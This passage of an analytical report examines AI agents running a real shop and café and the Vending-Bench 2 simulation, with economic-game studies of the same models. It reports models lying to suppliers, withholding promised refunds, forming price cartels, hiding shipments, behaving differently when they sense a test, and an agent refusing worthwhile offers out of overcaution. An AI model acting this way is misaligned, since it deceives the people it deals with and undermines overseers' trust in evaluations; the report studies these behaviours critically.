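This figure makes sense only if it means earnings after paying for the goods. Rent of $7,500 a month is about $247 a day. Fortune reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and Spider's Web gives their pay as $22 to $24 an hour. At 40 hours a week each, their wages come to about $263 a day, which brings rent and wages to about $510 a day. If the shop kept half of every sale after paying for the goods, it would have to sell about $1,020 worth a day to cover both.

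It has sold far less than that. In September, etailment reported sales of about $20,000 in five months, or roughly $130 a day. At the same prices, the shop would have needed nearly eight times as many customers. The founders were right to doubt Luna's prediction in April that the shop would make a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported both the prediction and their doubt.

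The shop's remaining balance, a little over $60,000 in mid-September, makes its finances look better than they are. Over five months, rent and wages would have come to about $78,000, and the AI cost about $20,000. Sales brought in only about $20,000, leaving a gap of $78,000 before the cost of stock. The balance fell by less than $40,000, so Andon Labs is probably paying some of the bills from another account. It legally employs the staff and may well pay their wages itself.

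A loss on this scale may still be worth it to Andon Labs. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. That is a bit harsh on a company whose business is testing models, but nobody would close a shop that serves as marketing just because it sold too little.

The most recent visit was in September 2026, by a reporter from the local news site SFGATE. Slashdot wrote in its headline for the story that the shop had no customers and nothing useful, and was losing money fast. Petersson told KTVU that Andon Labs would switch the shop to better models as they came out. The shop still ran on a Claude model in the summer, but Andon Labs doesn't seem to have said which version.

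### A 99% discount

The café opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000, and Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing an Associated Press story, reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Customers could order from a barista or talk to Mona over a phone, according to Antena 3's *Prima cafenea gestionată de AI s-a deschis la Stockholm*.

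Petersson described the café's best-known concession in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, an industry conference, in the summer of 2026. A customer asked for a 99% discount, and Mona replied, in his paraphrase, "Absolutely. No worries." He said this was partly why Andon Labs replaced Gemini.

One such discount costs very little. Suppose that a coffee sells for $5 and the ingredients cost $1. At 5 cents, and if the customer values the coffee at its menu price, the café's share of the surplus is

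(0.05 − 1) / (5 − 1) = −24%

which is much better than the −96% from the $50 of store credit that an office agent sold for $1. The café lost 95 cents, and nobody can drink a thousand coffees.

The discount is more useful as evidence about why agents give things away, because most of the usual explanations don't fit it. Gullibility is a poor explanation because, in Petersson's account, the customer offered no reason, so Mona had no false claim to believe. Ignorance of costs is a poor one too, since hardly anything makes a profit at 1% of its price and Mona didn't need to look up what a coffee costs to make. Kindness fits a little better, but a kind café owner would more likely give a free coffee to somebody who couldn't afford one than take 99% off for anyone who asks. That leaves simple compliance, which the instruction to be easygoing may have encouraged.

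Claudius's published instructions didn't ask it to be easygoing, so the two agents' records aren't quite comparable on this point. Petersson also told the story for laughs, and he didn't say what came before the request or whether the barista charged the reduced price.

### Gloves, eggs and the café's losses

Landymore reports that by 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained most of the spending.

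Mona spent some of the rest on things the café couldn't use, including 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs' technical staff said that Mona forgot past orders once they had left its context window.

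That could explain a second box of gloves, but a perfect record of past orders would not have helped with the 120 eggs that, according to PYMNTS, Mona ordered for a kitchen with no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode.

The café's early sales are also odd. Antena 3 reported 50 to 80 customers a day in the first week, and Observer put that week's sales at about $1,068. If the café opened every day, that is only $2 to $3 per customer, less than a coffee usually costs in Stockholm. Many visitors must have come to look around or talk to Mona without buying anything. Some may have talked Mona into a low price, but this is unlikely to explain the average, since it would have taken a great many 99% discounts and somebody would probably have reported them.

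Petersson said in his talk that Gemini had lost 6,000 on the café in a few months, but he didn't name the currency. His chart showed profit before fixed costs, so the loss including rent would have been larger. About a month before the talk, Andon Labs had moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### GPT-5.5 turns down an influencer

Petersson found the new agent much harder to manipulate, but thought it sometimes went too far. An influencer came into the café and offered to advertise it to 17,000 followers in exchange for something free. Mona refused outright, though Petersson thought the offer looked like a worthwhile investment.

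He is probably right about the arithmetic. Suppose that the free item costs the café $2 to make, and that an extra customer brings in $3 after ingredients. The café gains on average if

3N > 2

where N is the number of extra customers it can expect. Two such customers for every three posts would be enough. Even if only one follower in a hundred lives in Stockholm, that leaves 170 people who might hear about a café where an AI is the boss, which is an easy thing to be curious about.

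A shopkeeper still has reasons to be wary. The influencer might never post anything, or the followers might be fake. If the offer works, other people will make it too, as they did after Claudius rewarded its "legal influencer". But the café could have dealt with these risks by looking up the account, asking for the post first and limiting itself to one such deal a week. Claudius gave away a tungsten cube and Mona refused to give away a coffee or a bun, both without checking anything or, it seems, considering what the promotion was worth.

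Petersson guessed that OpenAI trains its models very hard to resist jailbreaks, meaning attempts to talk a model out of its rules. This is plausible, because a stranger who promises a vague future benefit in return for an exception resembles a manipulator, and a model that has learned to reject such offers might reject honest ones too. But the guess rests on one reported refusal. Andon Labs may also have changed the instructions when it changed the model, since it had reason to prevent another 99% discount.

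### Losses that don't show up in the accounts

An agent that refuses too much is harder to detect than one that gives too much away. Anyone can see the 99% discount in the café's records as a sale of a few cents, but refusing the influencer left no such record, and the agent will never learn how many customers the post would have brought.

GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake about the café's opening hours. When Andon Labs asked it to justify them, it analysed past sales and concluded that the current hours were best because the café had made no sales at other times, when it had always been closed.

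In November, Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reported that Mona had stopped buying pastries and fresh food for the café over the summer, after noticing that some of it went unsold and was thrown away. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Rubel Ali, one of the two baristas, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some saying they would never come back.

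Throwing away some pastries is normal for a good café. If a pastry costs c and sells for p, it is worth ordering one more as long as

qp > c

where q is the chance that the extra pastry sells. If each pastry costs $1.50 and sells for $4, the café should keep adding pastries until the last one has only a 37.5% chance of selling. It will then throw that pastry away on most days and still be better off. Waste falls to zero only when the café stops selling anything that can go stale. Mona seems to have treated the waste, which it could see, as the whole problem, while the customers who left without buying lunch didn't appear in its figures.

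Mona avoided a small, visible cost both when it cut the pastries and when it refused the influencer, and each time it gave up a larger gain that it had no record of. This looks more like a general reluctance to risk a loss than firmness towards customers, though Kenh14's account is second-hand and the influencer is a single case.

By November any discount would have had a tiny effect. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the bill for running Mona matched or exceeded the takings. If the café made ten sales at $5 each, a 20% discount for every customer would have cost it $10 a day, which it could have earned back with a few extra lunches.

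Customers may also have had less opportunity to ask for discounts. According to Kenh14, the wall phone for talking to Mona kept repeating the opening hours. Customers can't negotiate with an agent that doesn't respond, so a low number of concessions in the autumn wouldn't show that the agent had good judgment.

### One café and two models

Petersson said GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better than Gemini, but added that Gemini ran the café while newspapers all over the world were writing about it, and GPT-5.5 took over after the publicity had faded. That difference is the main reason not to trust the comparison.

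The publicity could bias the comparison in either direction. It brought in customers, which probably raised Gemini's sales. It also brought in people who wanted to test the AI, and they are the most likely to ask for 99% off. If GPT-5.5 had fewer of these customers, it would have granted fewer unreasonable discounts even if it was no firmer than Gemini.

Gemini's job was also harder because it had to find suppliers, get permits and guess how much a new café would sell. GPT-5.5 inherited working supplier accounts, several weeks of sales records and probably most of the 6,000 napkins, so it would have looked thriftier for a while even if it were no better at ordering.

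There is only one café, and the comparison rests on a single change of model, so anything else that changed at about the same time could explain the difference. The drop from 50 or more customers a day to fewer than ten sales might be due to the new model cutting the pastries or to the loss of novelty, and the sales figures don't show which. If Andon Labs had opened twenty cafés and given ten to each model, the effects of weather, press coverage and the occasional difficult customer would have tended to even out. Kenh14 adds that Andon Labs has since moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, so the November results may not reflect GPT-5.5 alone.

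### Replaying a decision

Andon Labs copies a real business and reruns one moment of it many times. It saves the agent's whole history up to a chosen point, along with the surrounding tools and messages. The copy continues from there in simulation, so the company can run it as often as it likes, with any model, without involving real customers.

A simulation built from scratch can also be run many times, but models sometimes work out that it isn't real and behave differently. A copied shop comes with months of real emails, orders and complaints. Petersson says this dramatically reduces the agents' suspicions, especially in the first few turns after the copy. In an on-stage demonstration, he copied the San Francisco shop and asked the copied agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. It answered that it was running "a very real store". This is encouraging, although an agent could suspect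 it was in a simulation without saying so.

He gave results for only one replay, from another Andon Labs project in which language models present radio stations. A listener had asked Gemini for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini had played it. Andon Labs put the same request to four models, 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

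Twenty-five trials are enough to separate these models. If a model really played the song 11.3% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 25 times in a row, because

(1 − 0.113)²⁵ ≈ 0.05

So Opus and GPT-5.5 might play it occasionally, but they are very unlikely to play it anywhere near half the time. We can't draw this kind of conclusion about any model from a single real request, like the one for 99% off.

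Petersson did not report replaying a discount request. The method would suit one well, since the customer at the café asked for 99% off in a single message. Andon Labs could copy the café as it was just before that message and see how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and a few Claude models agree to the discount.

It should also replay the influencer's offer, because a test with only bad requests would give top marks to an agent that refuses everything. A fairer score would be

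(share of good offers accepted) − (share of bad requests accepted)

An agent that always says yes or always says no scores zero. The café's two famous incidents aren't enough to calculate this score for either model, because Gemini got only the bad request and GPT-5.5 got only the arguably good offer. Gemini might have accepted both, and GPT-5.5 might have refused both. If so, changing the model replaced one kind of bad judgment with another.

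The choice of moments to replay also needs care. If Andon Labs replays the 99% request because Gemini failed it, the test is biased against Gemini, which may have handled a hundred other requests well. GPT-5.5 had no chance to make a similar mistake in the same weeks. Andon Labs would avoid this bias by picking requests at random from the café's records under both models.

The copied history could also influence the result. A GPT-5.5 agent placed in Gemini's café will find weeks of messages in which it apparently agreed to nearly everything, and the goal-drift study suggested that models tend to continue the pattern they find. Running each request with a history from each model would show how much of an agent's tendency to agree comes from the model and how much from the history.

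Replays will be less useful for the slower kind of persuasion that emptied the machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. After the copy is made, someone has to play the customer, and a simulated customer would have to be as inventive and stubborn as a reporter willing to send 140 messages. A long conversation also gives the agent more time to notice that the customer isn't real.

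## The same models running simulated vending machines

Andon Labs has only one café, but in its main simulation, Vending-Bench 2, it can give every model an identical shop and run the same year several times. Some Claude models there behaved very differently from Claudius. They lied to suppliers, promised refunds they didn't pay, and agreed with rivals to raise prices.

### A year of trading from $500

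In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine on a street in San Francisco, and has a simulated year to make money. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage into the machine and sets prices. The site costs $2 a day, so the starting money alone would cover 250 days. A run ends early if the model fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, and Andon Labs usually reports an average of five runs.

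The system prompt casts the model as Charles Paxton, an employee of Vendings and Stuff, which was Claudius's trading name. It makes the final balance the only measure of success and, as Manthorpe reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), tells the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise it.

Backlund and Petersson built the original Vending-Bench in early 2025 to test whether models could stay coherent over long periods. Each step was easy, so a model that failed after some months had probably lost track of what it was doing. The second version is harder because Andon Labs added troubles it had met with its real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or swap the goods, and even honest ones bargain. Reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers write in demanding refunds. Andon Labs also spelled out the scoring to give agents an exact target. This makes the scores easier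 to compare but also gives a model less reason to consider anything besides the balance.

### Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the later Claudius, and Sonnet 4.6, Luna's first model, also ran vending machines in the simulation.

Neither Sonnet was in the top ten on the September 2026 leaderboard, so both averaged less than tenth-placed GPT-5.6 Terra's $7,343. Both still ran the shop competently by the simulation's standards, since Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it.

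Sonnet 4.5 turned down chances to collude with rivals. It wrote in its reasoning that it was keeping to an "honest strategy" and that integrity mattered more than short-term gain. Andon Labs says that Claude models before Opus 4.6 often explained their good conduct in ethical terms like these.

Less is known about how Sonnet 4.6 dealt with people. Andon Labs lists Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as Claude models that deceived others in the simulation. Sonnet 4.6 isn't on the list, but the list may only include models the company wrote about.

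### Opus 4.6 and the refunds it kept

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged $8,017, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.6 also treated people worse than earlier models had.

In a case described by the business magazine Inc., the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and decided not to send the money. At the end of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World.

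A promised refund that never arrives is worse than a refusal, because the customer has no reason to complain until it is too late. Claudius had also given customers false assurances, but it gained nothing from them, whereas Opus 4.6 knowingly saved money by not paying the refunds it had promised.

It also lied to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, but it had been ordering from their competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. The lie got it a 40% price cut. It also claimed that rivals had quoted 50 to 80 cents for crisps, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation.

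These lies were probably worth far more than the withheld refunds. Suppose a can costs the shop $1 and sells for $2. A 40% price cut from the supplier raises the profit on each can from $1 to $1.40, so the extra profit on nine cans covers a $3.50 refund. Even if the withheld refunds came to $400 over the year, that is only 5% of the final balance, so Opus 4.6 could have paid them and still beaten Gemini comfortably.

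By contrast, Andon Labs thought OpenAI's GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before getting the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and energy drinks for $6.

### Price fixing in the Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several models at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores them separately. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the models are told that their rivals are AI agents but see only human pseudonyms, and they can report each other to the management.

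Shoppers in the Arena nearly always buy the cheapest option, which makes collusion tempting but hard to keep up. Suppose two machines each pay $1 for a can, and shoppers want 20 cans a day. If both agree to charge $2, each sells ten cans and makes $10 a day. If one breaks the agreement and charges $1.90, it sells all 20 cans and makes $18, while the other makes nothing. The other then cuts its price too, and once both are down to $1.10, each makes only $1 a day.

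Shoppers pay more when the sellers make an agreement. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after it joined one. If a can costs the seller $1 and is worth $3 to the buyer, raising the price from $2 to $2.68 increases the seller's share of the surplus from 50% to 84%.

Opus 4.6 organised a cartel with all three of its rivals that brought the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied having done so months later. When a rival badly needed stock, Opus 4.6 sold it chocolate bars at a steep markup. Opus 4.8 colluded less often, but it threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

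Claude Fable 5 proposed every cartel in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs are very few, Andon Labs also ran other business simulations of its own, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

The gap is suggestive, but if the two models were equally prone to collude, one at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination. Andon Labs allowed for this and found that coordination still made up more than twice as large a share of Fable 5's emails as of the other model's. Fable 5's reasoning is perhaps better evidence than the counts. In it, the model wrote that price fixing was unethical and illegal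 "even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization".

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces, while its rivals GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 broke two and one, respectively. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across the six games.

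Opus 5's broken truces are a bad sign for anyone who makes a deal with it, but they would have benefited shoppers, since a seller usually breaks a price agreement by charging less. GPT-5.6 Sol also proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026).

Opus 5 earned its balance of $11,182 in the single-player version, where it had no rivals to collude with. The magazine gives that figure right after describing the cartels, which could suggest that the money came from them. In the Arena, Opus 5 averaged about $7,000, second to GPT-5.6 Sol's roughly $7,400.

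### Opus 4.8 deceived less and earned less

In May 2026, Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, and price fixing was the only bad behavior that remained from earlier models. Opus 4.8 also made much less money, but most of its mistakes had little to do with honesty.

It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which is more than Opus 4.6 made in an average year. It often left the machine mostly empty. In the Arena it priced Coke well above its rivals and held the price when sales stopped, writing about "premium positioning". (Luna had cited market positioning too.)

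In its system card for Opus 4.8, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several kinds of agent work. One weakness was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. A dishonest wholesaler's email is a similar danger, because it is also written to make the model act against its user's interests, so the scam losses look like part of a wider weakness.

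Opus 4.8 earned less at the "Max" reasoning setting than at "High", though it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window sooner, so the agent had to replace its history with a summary more than twice as often and forgot more. Fable 5 earned about the same at every setting.

Honesty could still explain part of the gap in bargaining. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, perhaps partly by bluffing. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Fable 5 lied and colluded, yet it did worse than Opus 4.7 when running a machine alone and finished last in the Arena.

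### Later models

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 six times each. Because models often misremember prices, it counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it took the prices it had been paying, cut each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts. In another run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. That supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5.5 also refused to give customers refunds.

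GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and its notes set out a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

By November a Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was in first place with $16,484, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was twelfth.

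| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld refunds, invented quotes, organised a cartel | Andon Labs, Claude World |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking | Andon Labs |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never joined a cartel | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels in all six Arena games, eleven broken truces | Andon Labs, TechRepublic |
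| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, lied to suppliers, refused refunds | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Small orders and weak bargaining | 新智元 |

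The table shows no clear link between earning well and behaving badly. Small differences in earnings mean little, since Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245 but Andon Labs gives error margins of $2,094 and $1,181 on the two averages. The research group Epoch AI also reports these figures in *Vending-Bench 2*, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. Epoch AI cites an estimate that about $63,000 could be earned in the year, so even the best models have probably missed most of the available money.

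A final balance also doesn't show whether a model negotiated hard or lied. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer vending benchmark, makes the general point that final results show little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Andon Labs reads the models' messages and reasoning to find out, but it chooses which examples to publish.

### Why the agents dealt so hard

The instruction may well be the cause. Someone told that only the final balance counts, and to do whatever it takes, could reasonably conclude that bluffing is allowed. Few people think a poker player who bluffs is a liar, and a model might see the benchmark the same way. But a model that drops its honesty whenever the instructions sound like a game will sometimes mistake real work for a game, because real employers also say "whatever it takes" without meaning fraud.

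The wording can't explain the differences between models, though, because Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra took the same test and behaved far better. At most, some models treat it as permission to behave badly. Andon Labs could measure its effect fairly cheaply by running Opus 5 again without that phrase, and then with an added request to trade honestly.

Andon Labs thinks that models will misbehave if their training rewarded them for it, and that they then look for excuses because they don't like to think of themselves as bad. The first claim is plausible. An AI company that wants to teach a model business skills might have it run many simulated companies and reinforce whatever raises profits. If the simulated suppliers believed invented quotes, the model would learn to invent them, even if no one intended it.

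Opus 4.8's deception and commercial skill fell together, which would fit this explanation if Anthropic had cut back on such training. But the two models will have differed in many other ways, and a general weakness against adversaries explains the scams just as well. The second half of Andon Labs' view, about how models like to think of themselves, is harder to test. Fable 5's talk of plausible deniability reads like a search for an excuse, but it could also be an imitation of how people write about price fixing.

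Andon Labs found that Fable 5 would lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the company tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct that was easy to detect, regardless of the harm, which would be worrying if true. Another possible explanation is that insurance fraud is a clear-cut crime that any safety training might cover, while plenty of respectable buyers haggle with a made-up quote.

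### Models that notice the simulation

A model has less reason to treat customers fairly if it recognizes that they are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 also often recognized the simulation, and Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 had recognized it too. If this is why the models cheated, the results may be weak evidence of how they would treat real people.

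Awareness can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought this was probably against the rules, and it wondered what punishment Andon Labs might have programmed. Its good conduct would then depend on whether it thought someone was checking.

Fable 5.2 took this furthest. It recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from the original paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier closed down and a test question when a customer complained. It was partly right, since the benchmark's published rules do include failing suppliers and demands for refunds. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than it needed to for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of its low score.

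A test outside the simulation suggests how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice acknowledges that this was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance.

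Anthropic looks inside its models for awareness of being tested. Reviewers who could see the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, a sister model of Fable 5.2, judged that treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that this figure shows neither the direction nor the size of the change. The objection also applies to Vending-Bench. Fable 5 seems to have behaved worse because it knew it was being tested, while Fable 5.2 seems to have behaved more timidly, so one can't simply apply the same correction for awareness to every model's record.

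### Shoppers who never ask for anything

The detail that Fable 5.2 remembered from the paper was how the shoppers work. Each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which sets how sharply sales fall as the price rises. A simple version of such a rule is

q = B × (1 − e × (p − r) / r)

where q is the number sold per day, B the base level, e the elasticity, p the price and r the reference price. Vending-Bench 2 also takes account of the season, the weather and the day of the week.

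Suppose a drink costs the shop $1 and the shop sells ten a day at the reference price of $2, for a daily profit of $10. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 25% discount raises sales to 13.75 a day but cuts the profit to about $6.90. The best price is about $2.17, for a profit of $10.20. The simulated shoppers don't haggle, and a model can find the best price by trial and error.

Claudius's customers joked, complained and pleaded for discounts on Slack. The buyers in the simulation, by contrast, are a formula, so they can't point out that a colleague paid less or be disappointed when the model raises the price of water to $3.

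The pressure in the simulation comes mostly from suppliers and rivals who want the agent's money. Vending-Bench therefore tests one kind of exploitability, and Opus 4.8 did badly on that test. But a model suspicious enough to refuse a wholesaler's $9,000 membership may still give a friendly regular customer 25% off.

Refund requests are the closest match to the office chats, because a customer with a complaint asks the shop for money, but even these are easy to refuse in the simulation. Andon Labs doesn't list the shop's reputation among the things that affect sales, and if reputation has no effect, a model can ignore every complaint and keep the money without losing customers. The score also doesn't distinguish honest complaints from invented ones, so a model gains as much by refusing to refund a customer who bought stale crisps as by refusing one who made up a complaint. Andon Labs could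 measure the difference by deciding in advance which complaints are true and counting how many of each kind the model refunds.

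## What these models do in dictator and ultimatum games

Vending-Bench doesn't test whether a model would give shoppers what they ask for, because its simulated shoppers never ask for anything. The dictator game tests this more directly, because the model can give away part of a sum and gets nothing in return. Researchers have tested several of the models that ran shops, or closely related models, in this game and the ultimatum game. Most of the models gave more than people usually do, but the amounts depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

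### Sonnet 3.7 gives away 41 points

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Anthropic's first shop, along with models from four other developers. They told Sonnet 3.7 that it had 100 points, that its partner had none, and that everything else, including any future interaction, was uncertain. They then asked how many points it would give. Across 100 separate trials, it gave an average of 41.0% of its points, compared with a little over 25% for people.

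They then repeated the test with extended thinking, a setting in which Claude writes out its reasoning before answering. The average gift fell to 32.1%, still a little above the human figure.

In the ultimatum game, Li and Shirado cast the models only as responders. They asked for the lowest offer the model would accept, and Sonnet 3.7's answers averaged 20.1 points, or 22.1 with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, the standard deviation was only 0.7 points. Ninety-eight answers of 20 and two of 25 would produce that mean and standard deviation. Researchers often mention that people tend to reject offers below about 20%, so Sonnet 3.7 may have been repeating a number from its training data.

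Sonnet 3.7 was also willing to punish a selfish partner. In another game, it had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing back, and it could then give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. It did so in 92 of 100 trials, or 74 with extended thinking. But the experimenters told it plainly what the partner had done, so it never had to decide whether to believe anyone.

### Sonnet 4.5 and the pot of rupees

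Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the later Claudius, was one of ten models that Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They used instructions from an experiment in Indian villages and asked the models to respond as if they were human. The pot ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and the model's existing wealth was either zero or 493 rupees. They ran each combination of pot size and existing wealth 150 times.

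The original experimenters wanted to see many low offers, so they told proposers that offering the minimum possible would let them leave with the most money. The villagers offered 19% on average, about half of what proposers usually offer. Sonnet 4.5 got the same advice and offered 37%. When it played the dictator with similar advice, it gave 41%.

This looks generous, but Sonnet 4.5 oddly gave less when the other player could reject the offer. A selfish player should offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, and a kind player has no reason to offer less. Polachek and colleagues conclude that Sonnet 4.5 and four other models failed to see the strategic difference between the games. They may be right, but they also argued at greater length for low offers in their ultimatum instructions, explaining that a sensible responder would accept any positive amount. A model persuaded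 by this argument would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood both games.

The other recent models did offer more in the ultimatum game. GPT-5, which ran one of Andon Labs' office machines in 2025, offered 45% there and gave 34% as a dictator. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 37% and gave 22%. Claude Opus 4.5 offered 19% and gave only 3%. (Polachek and colleagues label two of these models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers they list belong to GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.)

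The gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 is surprising because Anthropic released both in the autumn of 2025. One gave away about twelve times as much as the other. If Anthropic's training for helpfulness makes its models generous, it evidently doesn't do so for every model in every game.

### The newer shopkeepers

There appear to be no published results in either game for Claude Sonnet 4, which ran the Happy Hour promotion, or GPT-5.5, which took over the Stockholm café. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including Luna's first model, Sonnet 4.6, and Mona's first model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the ultimatum game, however, the paper gives only a range for Anthropic's models, which offered 40% to 50%.

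The table includes closely related models where there are no figures for the model that ran the shop. The averages from Polachek and colleagues cover all five pot sizes, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model that ran a shop | Model tested | Average dictator gift | Average ultimatum offer | Lowest offer accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Same | 41% | – | 20% | Li and Shirado |
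| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Same, with extended thinking | 32% | – | 22% | Li and Shirado |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Same | 41% | 37% | – | Polachek and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's models as a group | – | 40–50% | – | Affonso |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% | – | Polachek and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | – | Polachek and colleagues |

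Sonnet 3.7 is the only shopkeeper in the table with both a dictator gift and a rejection threshold, but these studies did not measure its ultimatum offers. The two figures of 41% are less comparable than they look, because only Sonnet 4.5 was advised to give as little as possible.

Affonso does give figures for each model in games of cooperation such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Across ten such games, Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 71% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 69%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36%.

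Cooperation can be selfish, because it may persuade the other player to cooperate in later rounds. The last round is closer to a dictator game, because the other player has no later chance to reciprocate. In that round, the tenth, Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 59% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. Affonso interprets the continued cooperation of Anthropic's best models as cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have planned for the end of the game.

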